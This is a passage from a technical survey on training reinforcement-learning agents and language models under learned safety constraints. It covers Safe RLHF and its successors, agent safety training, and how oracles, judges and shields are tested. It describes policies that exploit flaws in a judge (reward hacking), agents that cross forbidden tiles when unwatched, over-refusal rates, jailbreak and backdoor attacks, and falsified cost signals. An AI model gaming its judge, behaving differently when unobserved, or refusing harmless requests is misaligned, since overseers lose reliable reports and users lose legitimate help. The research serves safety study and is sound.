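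Among the methods for simulators, RLSF suits rules about the current state that the agent breaks for long stretches, such as a speed limit. For brief collisions, it needs a label on every step, and a contact sensor would be a better oracle. TraCeS works better when the limit applies to a total that builds up over the run, or when nobody knows the budget. Preferences are useful for comfort or aggressive driving, which people can compare more easily than they can measure, but the designer still needs some safe and unsafe labels to set the limit.

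The choice should also depend on whether a method is likely to be too cautious or too permissive. RLSF with long segments tends to be too cautious, which an engineer can notice because the reward stays low. The standard preference model tends to be too permissive, and so does a constraint inferred from demonstrators who had no reason to enter a dangerous place. These errors are easy to miss because they raise the reward.

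## Using learned constraints to train language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms of reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself. A complete response is a trajectory, which training methods usually evaluate as a whole.

Nobody has a formula for a helpful response, so developers learn the reward from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Training also penalises the language model for moving too far from its starting version, as measured by KL divergence, because response quality can drop when a model is optimised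 for the learned reward without limit.

A single score works badly for responses to harmful requests. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a refusal is safe but unhelpful, and a detailed plan is the opposite. An annotator who can give only one preference has to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked responses to the same prompt once for each quality. They agreed with one another in 69 per cent of cases on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

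The helpfulness rankings train the reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model C, which is the learned oracle. As in PbCRL, harmful responses should have a cost above 0 and harmless ones a cost below 0.

Ideally, the cost of every response to every prompt would be at most 0. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

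maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where x is the prompt, y is the response, and the designer chooses d. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, as in PPO-Lagrangian.

The parameter d is meant to control how often the model responds harmfully, but a limit on the average cost can't do this reliably. If half of the responses have a cost of −10 and the other half a cost of 5, the average is −2.5. The model then meets the constraint with d = 2, even though the cost model classifies half of its responses as harmful.

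In practice the method worked much better than this worst case. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions, and trained it in three rounds, each with new responses, labels, reward models and cost models. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that still led to harmful responses and added them to the training data. Saunders and colleagues had recommended this kind of repeated labelling after the Road Runner failure.

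On a separate set of prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. (On this scale, borrowed from chess, leads of this size correspond to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons.)

Dai and colleagues also trained models with a fixed penalty on the cost, using seven weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. The gaps between the seven weights are wide, so a better-tuned weight might have come closer to Safe RLHF.

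The cost models matched the crowdworkers' safety labels in 95.6 per cent of test cases in the first round, but in only 84.5 and 85.9 per cent in the next two. The 2.45 per cent figure is more trustworthy than a score from the cost model because people judged the responses. Other researchers still use the published cost model. For example, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its harm signal from a version that matched 85.8 per cent of the labels.

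### A safety test before the model is accepted

Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets even the learned constraint. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test that can reject the model. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. The algorithm divides the prompts into a training set and a test set.
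2. It trains the model to maximise reward while keeping mean(C) + K · sd(C) at or below a limit τ, where sd is the standard deviation.
3. The trained model answers the m test prompts, and the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on its average cost, U = mean(C) + t · sd(C)/√m. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the failure rate δ that the designer accepts.
4. If U is at most 0, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

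The constraint in step 2 is deliberately pessimistic. Training selects a model that looks good on the training prompts, so its measured cost there is probably too low. The factor K adds a margin for this, which makes the model more likely to pass the test.

Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 5 and δ is 0.1. With 100 test prompts, the average cost has to be about −0.65 or lower to pass. With 4,000 prompts, −0.10 is enough.

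Under the theorem, the algorithm has a probability of at most δ of returning a model whose *expected learned cost* is above the limit. Like other guarantees that rest on an oracle's answers, this one does not cover true harm. The policy has also trained against the same cost model, so the test cannot detect any gap between learned cost and true harm that the policy has learned to exploit.

The threshold is also unreliable because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF used. Comparisons cannot determine the threshold, which is why PbCRL adds such labels. The bound therefore applies to a score whose zero may not separate harmful responses from harmless ones.

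Even for the learned cost, the guarantee limits only the average, and it assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may rephrase their requests to evade detection. The t-test also assumes that the average cost follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples.

The bound also covers all runs of the algorithm, including those that return no model. If training always produced an unsafe model, the test could still accept the model in up to one run in ten at δ = 0.1, and every accepted model would be unsafe.

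The proof as printed works only for τ = 0. The test compares the cost with 0 whatever τ is, so with τ = −4 a model with an average cost of −2 would pass despite exceeding its limit. Subtracting τ from each cost before the test corrects this.

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. For Llama 3.2-3B, GPT-4 compared responses from the HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF versions to 100 new prompts. It judged the HC-RLHF response more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and more harmless in 46 and less harmless in 29.

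To check the guarantee, they ran the algorithm 30 times on the smallest model with δ = 0.1. It never returned a model that broke the learned constraint on a large held-out set. Thirty successes are just enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 10 per cent. But every trained model passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would catch a model that breaks the constraint.

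In a second experiment, with a single run for each limit, both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12.

### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replaced the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty λ that applies only above the threshold d:

maximise E[R] − λ · max(0, E[C] − d).

Sun and colleagues used a penalty of the same shape for robots. Pandit and colleagues prove that the best solution earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy, and that its expected cost exceeds d by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of the reward. With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.01, λ has to be at least 1,000. (This is sufficient if rewards are never negative. If they can be as low as −R_max, which the theorem allows, λ has to be twice as large.)

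The name "certifiable" overstates what the method delivers. The theorem describes the exact optimum of this objective, and nobody can show that a trained language model has reached it. Pandit and colleagues also used a moderate λ in practice, without calculating R_max. Like HC-RLHF's bound, the theorem limits the average learned cost, but the method includes no statistical test of the finished model.

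The more interesting change is the new cost model, which Pandit and colleagues trained by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B-chat on 2,500 pairs of prompts and responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe, with no rankings. They argue that rankings distort the threshold, because a harmless response that is slightly riskier than other harmless ones loses its comparisons and may end up with a cost above 0. They add that k responses produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the comparisons outweigh the labels. This second point doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues printed, in which every comparison also includes the labels of both responses.

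Their evidence against the old cost model is stronger than this argument. People reviewed 1,000 responses from the model trained with the new method. The new cost model passed 898 as safe, and people confirmed 842 of those. The old cost model, from Safe RLHF, passed only 230, and people confirmed 217. About 6 per cent of the responses each cost model passed were unsafe, but the old one had wrongly flagged at least 625 safe responses. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to sensitive words. For example, the old model flagged a refusal for calling social engineering (tricking people into revealing information) dangerous and unethical.

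Dai and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about rankings. When they used the scores of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with their combined model. Both findings may be right. Labels are better evidence than rankings of where the threshold lies, but they don't show which of two harmful responses is worse, and training needs that comparison to improve a policy that still responds harmfully.

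People also compared responses to 1,172 prompts. They judged the new method's responses more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 677 cases and less harmless in 455, and more helpful in 602 and less helpful in 503. The new method changes both the cost model and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which helped. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training, the new cost model rated 106 of the new method's responses safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. These ratings are weaker evidence than the human judgments because the cost model is part of the method being tested.

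### Why a budget may have no effect

Many recent methods train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes a response more likely if it scores above the group's average. The algorithm divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, so that all groups have a similar influence.

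According to *Safety as a Budget* (2026), adding a safety budget to GRPO with an off-the-shelf safety scorer fails in two ways. First, the scorer's bias, not the budget, determines whether the multiplier rises or falls. The two-route robot had the same problem when its oracle missed half of the crossings.

Second, the standardisation can cancel the multiplier. Suppose two responses are equally helpful and only one is harmful, with a cost of 1. After the penalty, their scores differ by λ. Standardising turns the scores into 1 and −1 whether λ is 0.1 or 10, so raising λ has no effect on the update. *SafeDojo* avoids this in its robot training by standardising reward and cost separately and applying the multiplier afterwards.

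*Safety as a Budget* also keeps the multiplier outside the standardisation, and corrects the scorer with a few hundred labelled responses from training. In tests on models that process both images and text, harm on held-out prompts fell from 8.9 per cent with ordinary GRPO to 4.8 per cent. The correction needs few labels, so it is worth considering for anyone who trains against a learned cost. But the labels come from one stage of training, and the policy may later produce responses that the correction doesn't cover.

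*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers a different remedy. It presents two algorithms that learn from human preferences without fitting a reward model, and proves that they converge to the best policy. However, people must supply preferences while the policy trains, which is the labour that learned oracles were meant to save.

### Constraints on a model's internal representations

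A learned constraint can also control a model that has finished training. While a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, its hidden states. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn limits on these numbers from texts with safe and unsafe labels. Their method, SaP, first converts a hidden state into a list of features f. It treats the text as safe if

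φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K.

Each of these K inequalities defines a flat boundary, and together they enclose a region called a polytope. Training places safe texts inside all the boundaries and unsafe texts outside at least one.

As the model writes a response, the software checks the hidden state before each token. If the state lies outside the polytope, the software looks for the smallest change that would bring it back inside, and the model continues from the changed state. This works like the safety filter that adjusts a robot's acceleration near the stairs. The method involves no reinforcement learning, and *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) confirms that it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

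The idea comes from CoCoRL, which permits only mixtures of safe demonstrations. CoCoRL's exact calculation is too slow for thousands of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues train a classifier instead. This loses CoCoRL's guarantee, because a classifier can place an unsafe text inside the polytope. The software also takes only a few approximate steps towards the boundary, so the changed state may still lie outside the polytope.

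Chen and colleagues tested SaP against nine ways of provoking harmful responses. They trained it on examples of only the three most effective attacks on each model, so most of the attack types were unfamiliar. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Without SaP | With SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

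Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. But Ministral-8B produced incoherent text under many of the attacks, so a low attack success rate does not mean that the model refused sensibly.

An ordinary neural network with as many parameters as SaP classified held-out texts more accurately on all three models (97.3 per cent against 91.2 on Llama2-7B), but it was less effective at correcting hidden states. A constraint must therefore both classify existing texts accurately and give useful directions wherever the correction moves the hidden state.

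*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged, but uses reward and cost models like those of Safe RLHF. In its simplest version, the model writes several responses, and the software selects among them by reward minus λ times cost. Calculating λ, the only unknown, solves the problem with a limit on expected learned cost. When the method instead guides each token, it is only a heuristic. Choosing among complete responses also performed best in the experiments and came close to methods that retrain the model.

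### Agents that use tools

A language model that can delete files or send emails may do harm even if every sentence it writes is polite. The oracle therefore has to judge the whole sequence of tool calls, their results and the final response. Most training methods for these agents turn this judgement into a reward and set no limit on violations.

*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) labels prompts and tools as benign, malicious or sensitive. The label determines which behaviour earns a reward in a simulated environment. For a benign request, the agent should call the tool without asking. For a malicious one, it should refuse and make no tool call. For a sensitive one, such as deleting old files, it should ask the user first and respect the answer. The simulator chooses the user's answer at random.

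The first check for malicious requests only tested for the marker that opens a tool call. The agent could pass it by attempting the call without the marker, so the researchers added a classifier that recognises refusals. The Road Runner agent had similarly found a gap in its classifier.

The table shows results for two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, after training on threats from both users and tools. The first two rows measure resistance to harmful or risky requests. InjecAgent measures how often instructions hidden in a tool's output mislead the agent, and the last two rows measure whether it calls tools correctly.

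| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own malicious prompts (higher is safer) | 0.9 | 99.9 | 5.6 | 99.2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench (higher is safer) | 15.3 | 50.1 | 31.9 | 43.5 |
| InjecAgent (lower is safer) | 36.8 | 28.3 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| BFCL (higher is better) | 95.3 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 67.3 |
| BFCL-Live (higher is better) | 75.2 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 42.2 |

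The agents were almost perfect on prompts like those in training but much weaker on the public safety test. The 14B model also lost about 30 points on both public tests of tool use, although Sha and colleagues say that usefulness did not suffer much. Training only against malicious users made this model more vulnerable to malicious tools, raising its InjecAgent score from 12.4 to 51.4.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su et al., 2026) gives more detailed feedback. For each training task, GPT-5.1 writes a rubric of yes-or-no criteria covering four areas: tool choice, tool inputs, the final response and helpfulness. Programs check nearly all the criteria, and a judge model decides whether the agent refused. Each area gets a score between −1 and 1, and the reward is a weighted average of the four scores.

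Some criteria are "non-negotiable", but breaking one only gives its category a penalty score. If that score is −1 and the other three categories score 1, with equal weights, the run still scores 0.5 overall. GRPO would reinforce the run if the others in its group scored lower. A constraint would keep increasing the penalty for violations until they became rare enough.

RUBAS nevertheless reduced risk more than the simpler rewards. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the average risk score over four safety tests from 52.7 to 15.9 per cent, while the score was 24.2 with an adapted version of Sha and colleagues' reward and 26.0 with a single verdict from a safety classifier. Accuracy on BFCL fell from 83.7 to 79.5 per cent. On Qwen3-14B, the risk score with RUBAS was 24.8 per cent, only slightly lower than the 26.4 with the adapted reward, and one type of attack still succeeded in 78 per cent of cases.

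When people revised a sample of 200 automatic rubrics, their versions were generally stricter, so the automatic rubrics probably pass some behaviour that they should reject. Loye and colleagues recommend human confirmation for high-impact actions and monitoring after deployment.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) likewise combines safe tool use and appropriate refusals in a single reward for the whole run, without a separate budget.

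*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) trains an agent with an explicit constraint. The agent, based on Qwen2.5 7B, plays a general practitioner who orders tests, makes diagnoses and refers patients to specialists. A Lagrange multiplier penalises unsafe decisions, but the researchers capped it at 6 to keep training stable. If the agent gains more than 6 units of reward per unit of unsafe behaviour, the multiplier can't rise far enough to stop it and acts as a fixed penalty. The trained agent did better on both safety measures than one trained without the constraint, but still missed 82.1 per cent of the referrals that patients needed. The paper claims no formal safety guarantee.

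The experiments with Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF and Certifiable Safe RLHF all used open models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer. They do not show whether any commercial developer trains its deployed models under an explicit limit on harm. Dai and colleagues say Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, balances reward and cost with weights adjusted by hand, which amounts to a fixed penalty.

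## Testing the oracle and the policy it produced

A training run can end without a recorded violation because the policy is safe, or because the oracle missed the violations. The training logs may look the same in both cases, so a tester needs evidence from outside the oracle.

### How rare errors add up

As a hypothetical example, suppose a policy proposes 1 unsafe action per 100,000 steps and the oracle misses 1 per cent of unsafe actions. Over 10 million steps, the policy proposes 100 unsafe actions, of which the oracle blocks 99 on average. Now suppose further training changes the policy so that the oracle misses every unsafe action it proposes. At the same proposal rate, all 100 become violations, yet the log looks better than before because the oracle blocks nothing.

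The miss rate is hard to measure even when the policy stays the same. If an oracle catches all of 120 independent unsafe cases, the upper limit on its true miss rate is about 2.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. An oracle with that miss rate would catch all 120 about one time in twenty, and in the example it would lead to 2.5 expected violations. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes 299 cases without a miss, and a policy that makes one unsafe proposal per 100,000 steps needs about 30 million steps to produce that many. The limit applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, so a test on an untrained policy's mistakes doesn't cover the mistakes of the trained one.

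The number of violations depends on how often the policy proposes a bad action and how often the judge misses it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied these two rates to predict which flaw in a judge a policy would exploit first. They trained a small language model on maths problems, with another model judging its answers. Before training, they measured how often the small model produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted each kind.

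The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the kind of answer it exploited first had the highest product of the judge's error rate and the policy's frequency of giving that kind of answer. It had the judge's highest error rate in only 6 of those runs, and was the policy's most frequent kind of worthless answer in only 2. If there is time to fix only one flaw, it should be the one with the highest product, even if the judge has a higher error rate on another kind of answer. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one flaw with a rule. The policy exploited another each time, and the product had correctly predicted which one in three of these runs.

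These predictions cover only the start of an exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to a different worthless answer that the judge accepted even more often, so the measurement has to be repeated as the policy changes. The researchers had also planted the worthless answers in the policy's earlier training. The original model produced them only 19 times in 174,760 responses.

### Five checks

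The table lists the checks in the order in which a tester can make them, with the sign of failure for each.

| Check | What failure looks like in the logs |
|---|---|
| 1. Label recent behaviour of the current policy and count the oracle's false negatives | Reward rises and reported violations fall, but the number of missed violations stays level or grows |
| 2. Use a judge that is independent of the training oracle | The two judges agree, but a person finds violations that both passed |
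| 3. Count blocked proposals as well as violations | There are no violations, but the rate of blocked proposals stops falling |
| 4. Run the policy in a simulator with the shield off | Violations jump at once, mainly in states where the shield used to intervene |
| 5. Measure the reward lost to false positives | Violations are rare and reward is low, and a person finds many of the blocked actions safe |

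### Finding what the oracle missed

For the first check, most of the sample should come from behaviour that the oracle passed. Violations are rare there, so a small random sample may contain none. A second judge can pick out suspicious cases for a person to label, and the person should also label a random sample of the rest.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful, as an oracle for language models. Such a judge can refer its uncertain cases to a stronger one, but the stronger judge never receives its confident errors. On a set of responses with human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones (11.2 per cent) and never confidently flagged a harmless one.

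The researchers then trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using one minus Jev's probability as the reward for responses to harmful prompts. Two other judges scored the responses during training without affecting the reward. The researchers used these scores to calculate how many harmful responses Jev confidently passed, both as a share of all harmful responses and as a share of all responses to harmful prompts.

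The two figures can move in opposite directions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful and the judge passes 15 of them. Later, only 10 of 1,000 are harmful, and it passes 5. The share of harmful responses that it passes has risen from 15 to 50 per cent, but the amount, measured against all responses, has fallen from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent. Something similar happened in the main run, where the amount fell from 1.48 to 0.54 per cent. Training was quicker to remove the harm that Jev could detect than the harm it missed. A rise in the amount is the warning sign, because it means the policy is producing more harm that gets past the judge.

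The amount did rise, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs, when the researchers rounded Jev's probability to a verdict of 0 or 1. In the same runs, the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, fell from 28.7 per cent to 16.3 and 16.7, so a tester who looked only at that benchmark would have approved both policies.

Two people labelled 200 responses from the end of training. Where one of the other judges had raised a concern but Jev had confidently passed the response, the final human label was "harmful" in 13.3 per cent of cases, so the automatic figures greatly overstated how much harm Jev missed. Where both judges saw no problem, the label was "harmful" in 0.1 per cent of cases, but this group is much larger and could still contain more harmful responses than the first group. The two people agreed only slightly more often than chance, so many of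 these cases may have no clear answer.

An oracle needs a new test after each update. When a new version of Jev came out, Lee and colleagues ran it on all 4,324 of their test items, which cost 14 US cents. The new version missed 29 harmful responses, one fewer than the old version.

### How independent a second judge is

Judges tend to miss the same cases. Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier, also missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed. If their errors were independent, it would have missed about 3. People found 10 harmful responses among those Jev had confidently passed during training. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one.

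Using a judge from another company is therefore not enough. For a robot whose oracle looks at camera images, a contact sensor or the simulator's collision record is a better check because it doesn't depend on the images. For a language model, people need to do the checking.

A second reference judge can reveal a problem that the first one misses. When Lee and colleagues used another open classifier, WildGuard, as the training oracle, the amount of passed harm did not change according to one reference judge, but rose from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent in one of two runs according to the other. Most of the responses behind this rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Nobody audited these runs by hand, so it is unclear how much of the rise was real.

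*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses its evaluation judge only after training. One of its measures is the proportion of responses that exploit a flaw in the reward, counting only responses that the training reward scored above the earlier model's. A high proportion means that the reward itself favours the bad behaviour.

### Blocked proposals and runs without the shield

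A shield can keep violations at zero while the policy learns nothing about safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that researchers have seen policies unaware of a safety filter repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. A steady rate of blocked proposals is a sign of this. A falling rate is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the policy is learning to behave safely or that it is moving to unsafe actions the oracle misses. Distinguishing the two requires checking the sample of passed actions.

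Running the policy without the shield measures how much it depends on the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) compared four ways of training an agent in six grid worlds where it could see only part of its surroundings. Two of the training methods kept the shield fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. One then removed it suddenly, and the other phased it out by applying it with a probability that fell over time. The table gives the average number of violations over 5,000 episodes, with at most one per episode.

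| Training | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

In these grid worlds, even an agent whose shield was removed suddenly ended up safer than one that never had a shield. But in the Snake experiments of Könighofer and colleagues, policies trained with a shield did worse without it than a policy trained without one. One likely reason is that the grid-world agents kept learning after the shield was removed, while the Snake policies were tested without further training. Gradual removal still led to 27 violations in training, so it should be done in a simulator.

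Some designers don't intend the policy to run without its safety filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) accepts that the agent may come to depend on the filter, because the filter also stays on during evaluation. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the policy then learns tactics that seldom trigger an override. Testing such a system without the filter shows what would happen if the filter failed.

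### What caution costs

An inaccurate shield can discard safe actions that are also the best ones, as *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out. Counting the safe actions it blocks underestimates the lost reward, because the policy soon stops proposing them. In a simulator, the tester can train a second policy with the true constraint and compare the two policies' rewards.

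For language models, there is no true constraint to compare the oracle with, but a tester can use harmless requests that sound harmful. The original Qwen2.5-7B refused 17.9 per cent of the requests in one such set, OR-Bench-Hard. After training against Jev, it refused 47.8 per cent in one run and 76.9 per cent in another. Llama-3.1-8B, trained against the same oracle, went from refusing 28.7 per cent to 25.6 per cent in one run and 15.7 per cent in the other. How much harm a false positive does therefore depends on the policy as well as the oracle.

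Training against Jev also made Llama less helpful. Its answers won only 22.7 and 34.1 per cent of comparisons with the original model's. When Lee and colleagues added a reward for helpful answers to harmless prompts, these figures rose to 59.4 and 53.2 per cent, and at most 3.3 per cent of HarmBench attacks succeeded. Most of the lost helpfulness was therefore avoidable, at least for Llama. The Qwen model also improved but remained less helpful than it was originally.

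### Noisy labels

Random labelling mistakes seem to do limited damage. Low and colleagues added wrong labels to the training data of TraCeS, which learns from verdicts on whole runs. With up to 10 per cent noise, the true cost stayed near or below the limit on all tasks, and reward fell slightly. At 20 per cent, cost rose modestly on some tasks. TraCeS predicts the probability that a run is acceptable, and noise makes this prediction more variable, which tightens the method's constraint. Part of the damage therefore appears as lost reward instead of violations.

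*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* measured the error in the learned cost directly, using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match another. On a navigation task, 5 per cent wrong preferences raised the distance between the learned and true cost distributions from 16.8 to 24.5 for the paper's method, and from 42.7 to 53.4 for a standard preference model. The paper's method was therefore more accurate with wrong preferences than the standard model was without them, but they still increased its error by nearly half.

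The errors in both experiments were random, so they partly cancel out over many labels. If an oracle misses the same kind of case every time, the learner gets no correct labels for those cases to offset the wrong ones, and collecting more labels doesn't help. More labels may not help either if realisability fails, meaning the true constraint is not among the learner's candidates.

### Deliberate attacks

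An attacker can choose errors that do not cancel out. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (2019) studies an agent that learns by minimising a cost, which is its whole objective rather than a separate safety constraint. It gives conditions under which an attacker can make the agent learn any policy they want, even by falsifying the cost in only some states. The learning algorithm still converges if the false values are bounded, so a smooth learning curve is not evidence that the cost signal is genuine.

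A backdoor attack makes a policy misbehave when a chosen trigger appears. *PNAct* (2025) builds such an attack for safe reinforcement learning from examples of actions the agent should and shouldn't take, and reports that it increases constraint violations. The policy may still pass ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger.

Other attacks change what a finished policy observes. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) explains why constrained policies are vulnerable. If breaking the constraint would earn more reward, the optimal policy uses its whole budget, so any increase in cost breaks the limit. The two-route robot, for example, takes the fast route in exactly 25 per cent of its runs. If an attacker raises this to 30 per cent, the robot exceeds its budget, but its average reward rises from 7 to 7.2, so an operator who watches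 only the reward sees an improvement. Training to a limit slightly below the real one gives the policy some margin but slightly reduces its reward.

An attacker doesn't need access to the policy's internals. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who learns a constraint score and a model of the robot's movements from demonstrations. The attacker then uses both, along with a stand-in for the policy, to search for small changes to the observations that should lead to violations.

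The same paper warns against judging an attack by the cost per episode alone. Suppose a robot normally commits 10 violations in a 1,000-step episode, but under attack it commits 5 in 50 steps before the episode ends early. The cost per episode has halved, but the violation rate per step has risen tenfold. The logs should therefore include the rate per step and how often episodes end early.

### Safety rules written from one-bit warnings

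Can a language model work out a hidden safety rule if it only learns that something was dangerous? Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested this with a method called EPO-Safe. It changes the model's prompt and leaves its weights alone. The prompt contains a short list of rules, which at first says only that the model should navigate to the target efficiently. One round has three stages:

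1. The model plans and carries out several episodes under its current rules.
2. It receives the visible reward of each episode. An oracle also gives one bit per step, which marks the step as dangerous or not, without a reason.
3. The model compares the episodes, guesses what caused the warnings, and rewrites its rules for the next round.

Gallego ran three rounds of three episodes in each of five small grid worlds, with three random seeds and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each world has a visible reward and a hidden score that reflects what its designer wants. In Side Effects, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it straight down takes fewer steps and earns a visible reward of 45, but traps the box in a corner, so the hidden score is 35. A short detour scores 43 on both.

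After one round, the model learned and wrote down that entering the box's cell was dangerous from the north but safe from the west. A person can read and correct such a rule before deployment, which isn't possible with a neural network's weights.

Gallego compared this with a version that revised its rules from the visible reward alone. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's median hidden scores in the last round. The last column shows how much of its score without false warnings the model kept in a separate noise test, where half of all safe steps also triggered a warning.

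| Grid world | What is dangerous | Reward only | With warnings | Score kept with false warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects | Pushing a box into a corner | 35 | 43 | 81% |
| Off Switch | Disabling an interruption mechanism | 38 | 42 | 100% |
| Absent Supervisor | Crossing a forbidden tile when nobody is watching | 17 | 25 | 41% |
| Boat Race | Circling the track the wrong way | −10 | 20 | 100% |
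| Whisky & Gold | Taking an item that makes later actions random | 44 | 44 | 100% |

With warnings, the median number of dangerous steps in the last round was zero in every grid world. In Boat Race, the model chose the safe direction before it received any warnings, but without warnings its own reasoning led it to switch to the wrong direction within two rounds. Gallego also tested five text scenarios with the same kinds of danger, such as a database migration with a shortcut that destroys data. By the last round, both models triggered no warnings in these scenarios. A single bit for the whole episode also led to safe behaviour in the three grid worlds for which the paper lists results, sometimes one round later.

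In the noise test, false warnings lowered the hidden score by an average of 15 per cent, but percentages of this score are a poor measure of safety. In two of the five worlds, the false warnings cancelled everything the model had gained from the true ones. In Side Effects, the score fell from 43 to 35, which is what the model gets by trapping the box. In Absent Supervisor, it fell to 17, the score of a model that crosses the forbidden tile whenever nobody is watching.

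In Boat Race, the model ended up circling the wrong way when it received false warnings on only 5 per cent of safe steps, even though it coped well with higher rates. Gallego suspects that a few false warnings mislead the model, while many make it look for patterns before it draws a conclusion. The prompt had told the model that warnings might occasionally be noisy.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for Absent Supervisor. Its text reports a hidden score of 41 for both models, but its results table gives Claude a median of 25, with a range of 17 to 41. The noise test uses 41 as its starting point, which makes the fall to 17 a loss of 59 per cent. If the starting point were 25, the loss would be 32 per cent, and the average loss over the five worlds would be about 10 per cent.

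The noise test covered only false positives. Gallego expects missed dangers to be worse, because the model can filter out inconsistent warnings but can't learn from warnings it never receives. The reward-only version gives some idea of this, since its prompt reported "No safety warnings" after every episode and so amounted to an oracle that misses everything. The model's weights never changed, so the experiment also doesn't show how a policy would respond to millions of training steps with the same noisy oracle.

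### Why optimisation favours costs that are too low

A policy trained against a learned reward or cost can find behaviour that scores well only because the learned model is wrong about it. The longer the policy trains, the more of this behaviour it can find. This leads to over-optimisation, where the learned score keeps improving while the true result stalls or gets worse.

The problem can arise even if the oracle labels every step correctly, because the algorithm must still estimate the future cost of each action. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two averages 9. An algorithm that prefers the action with the lower estimate will therefore usually underestimate the cost. It then uses these low values to estimate the cost of earlier actions, so the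 error can build up.

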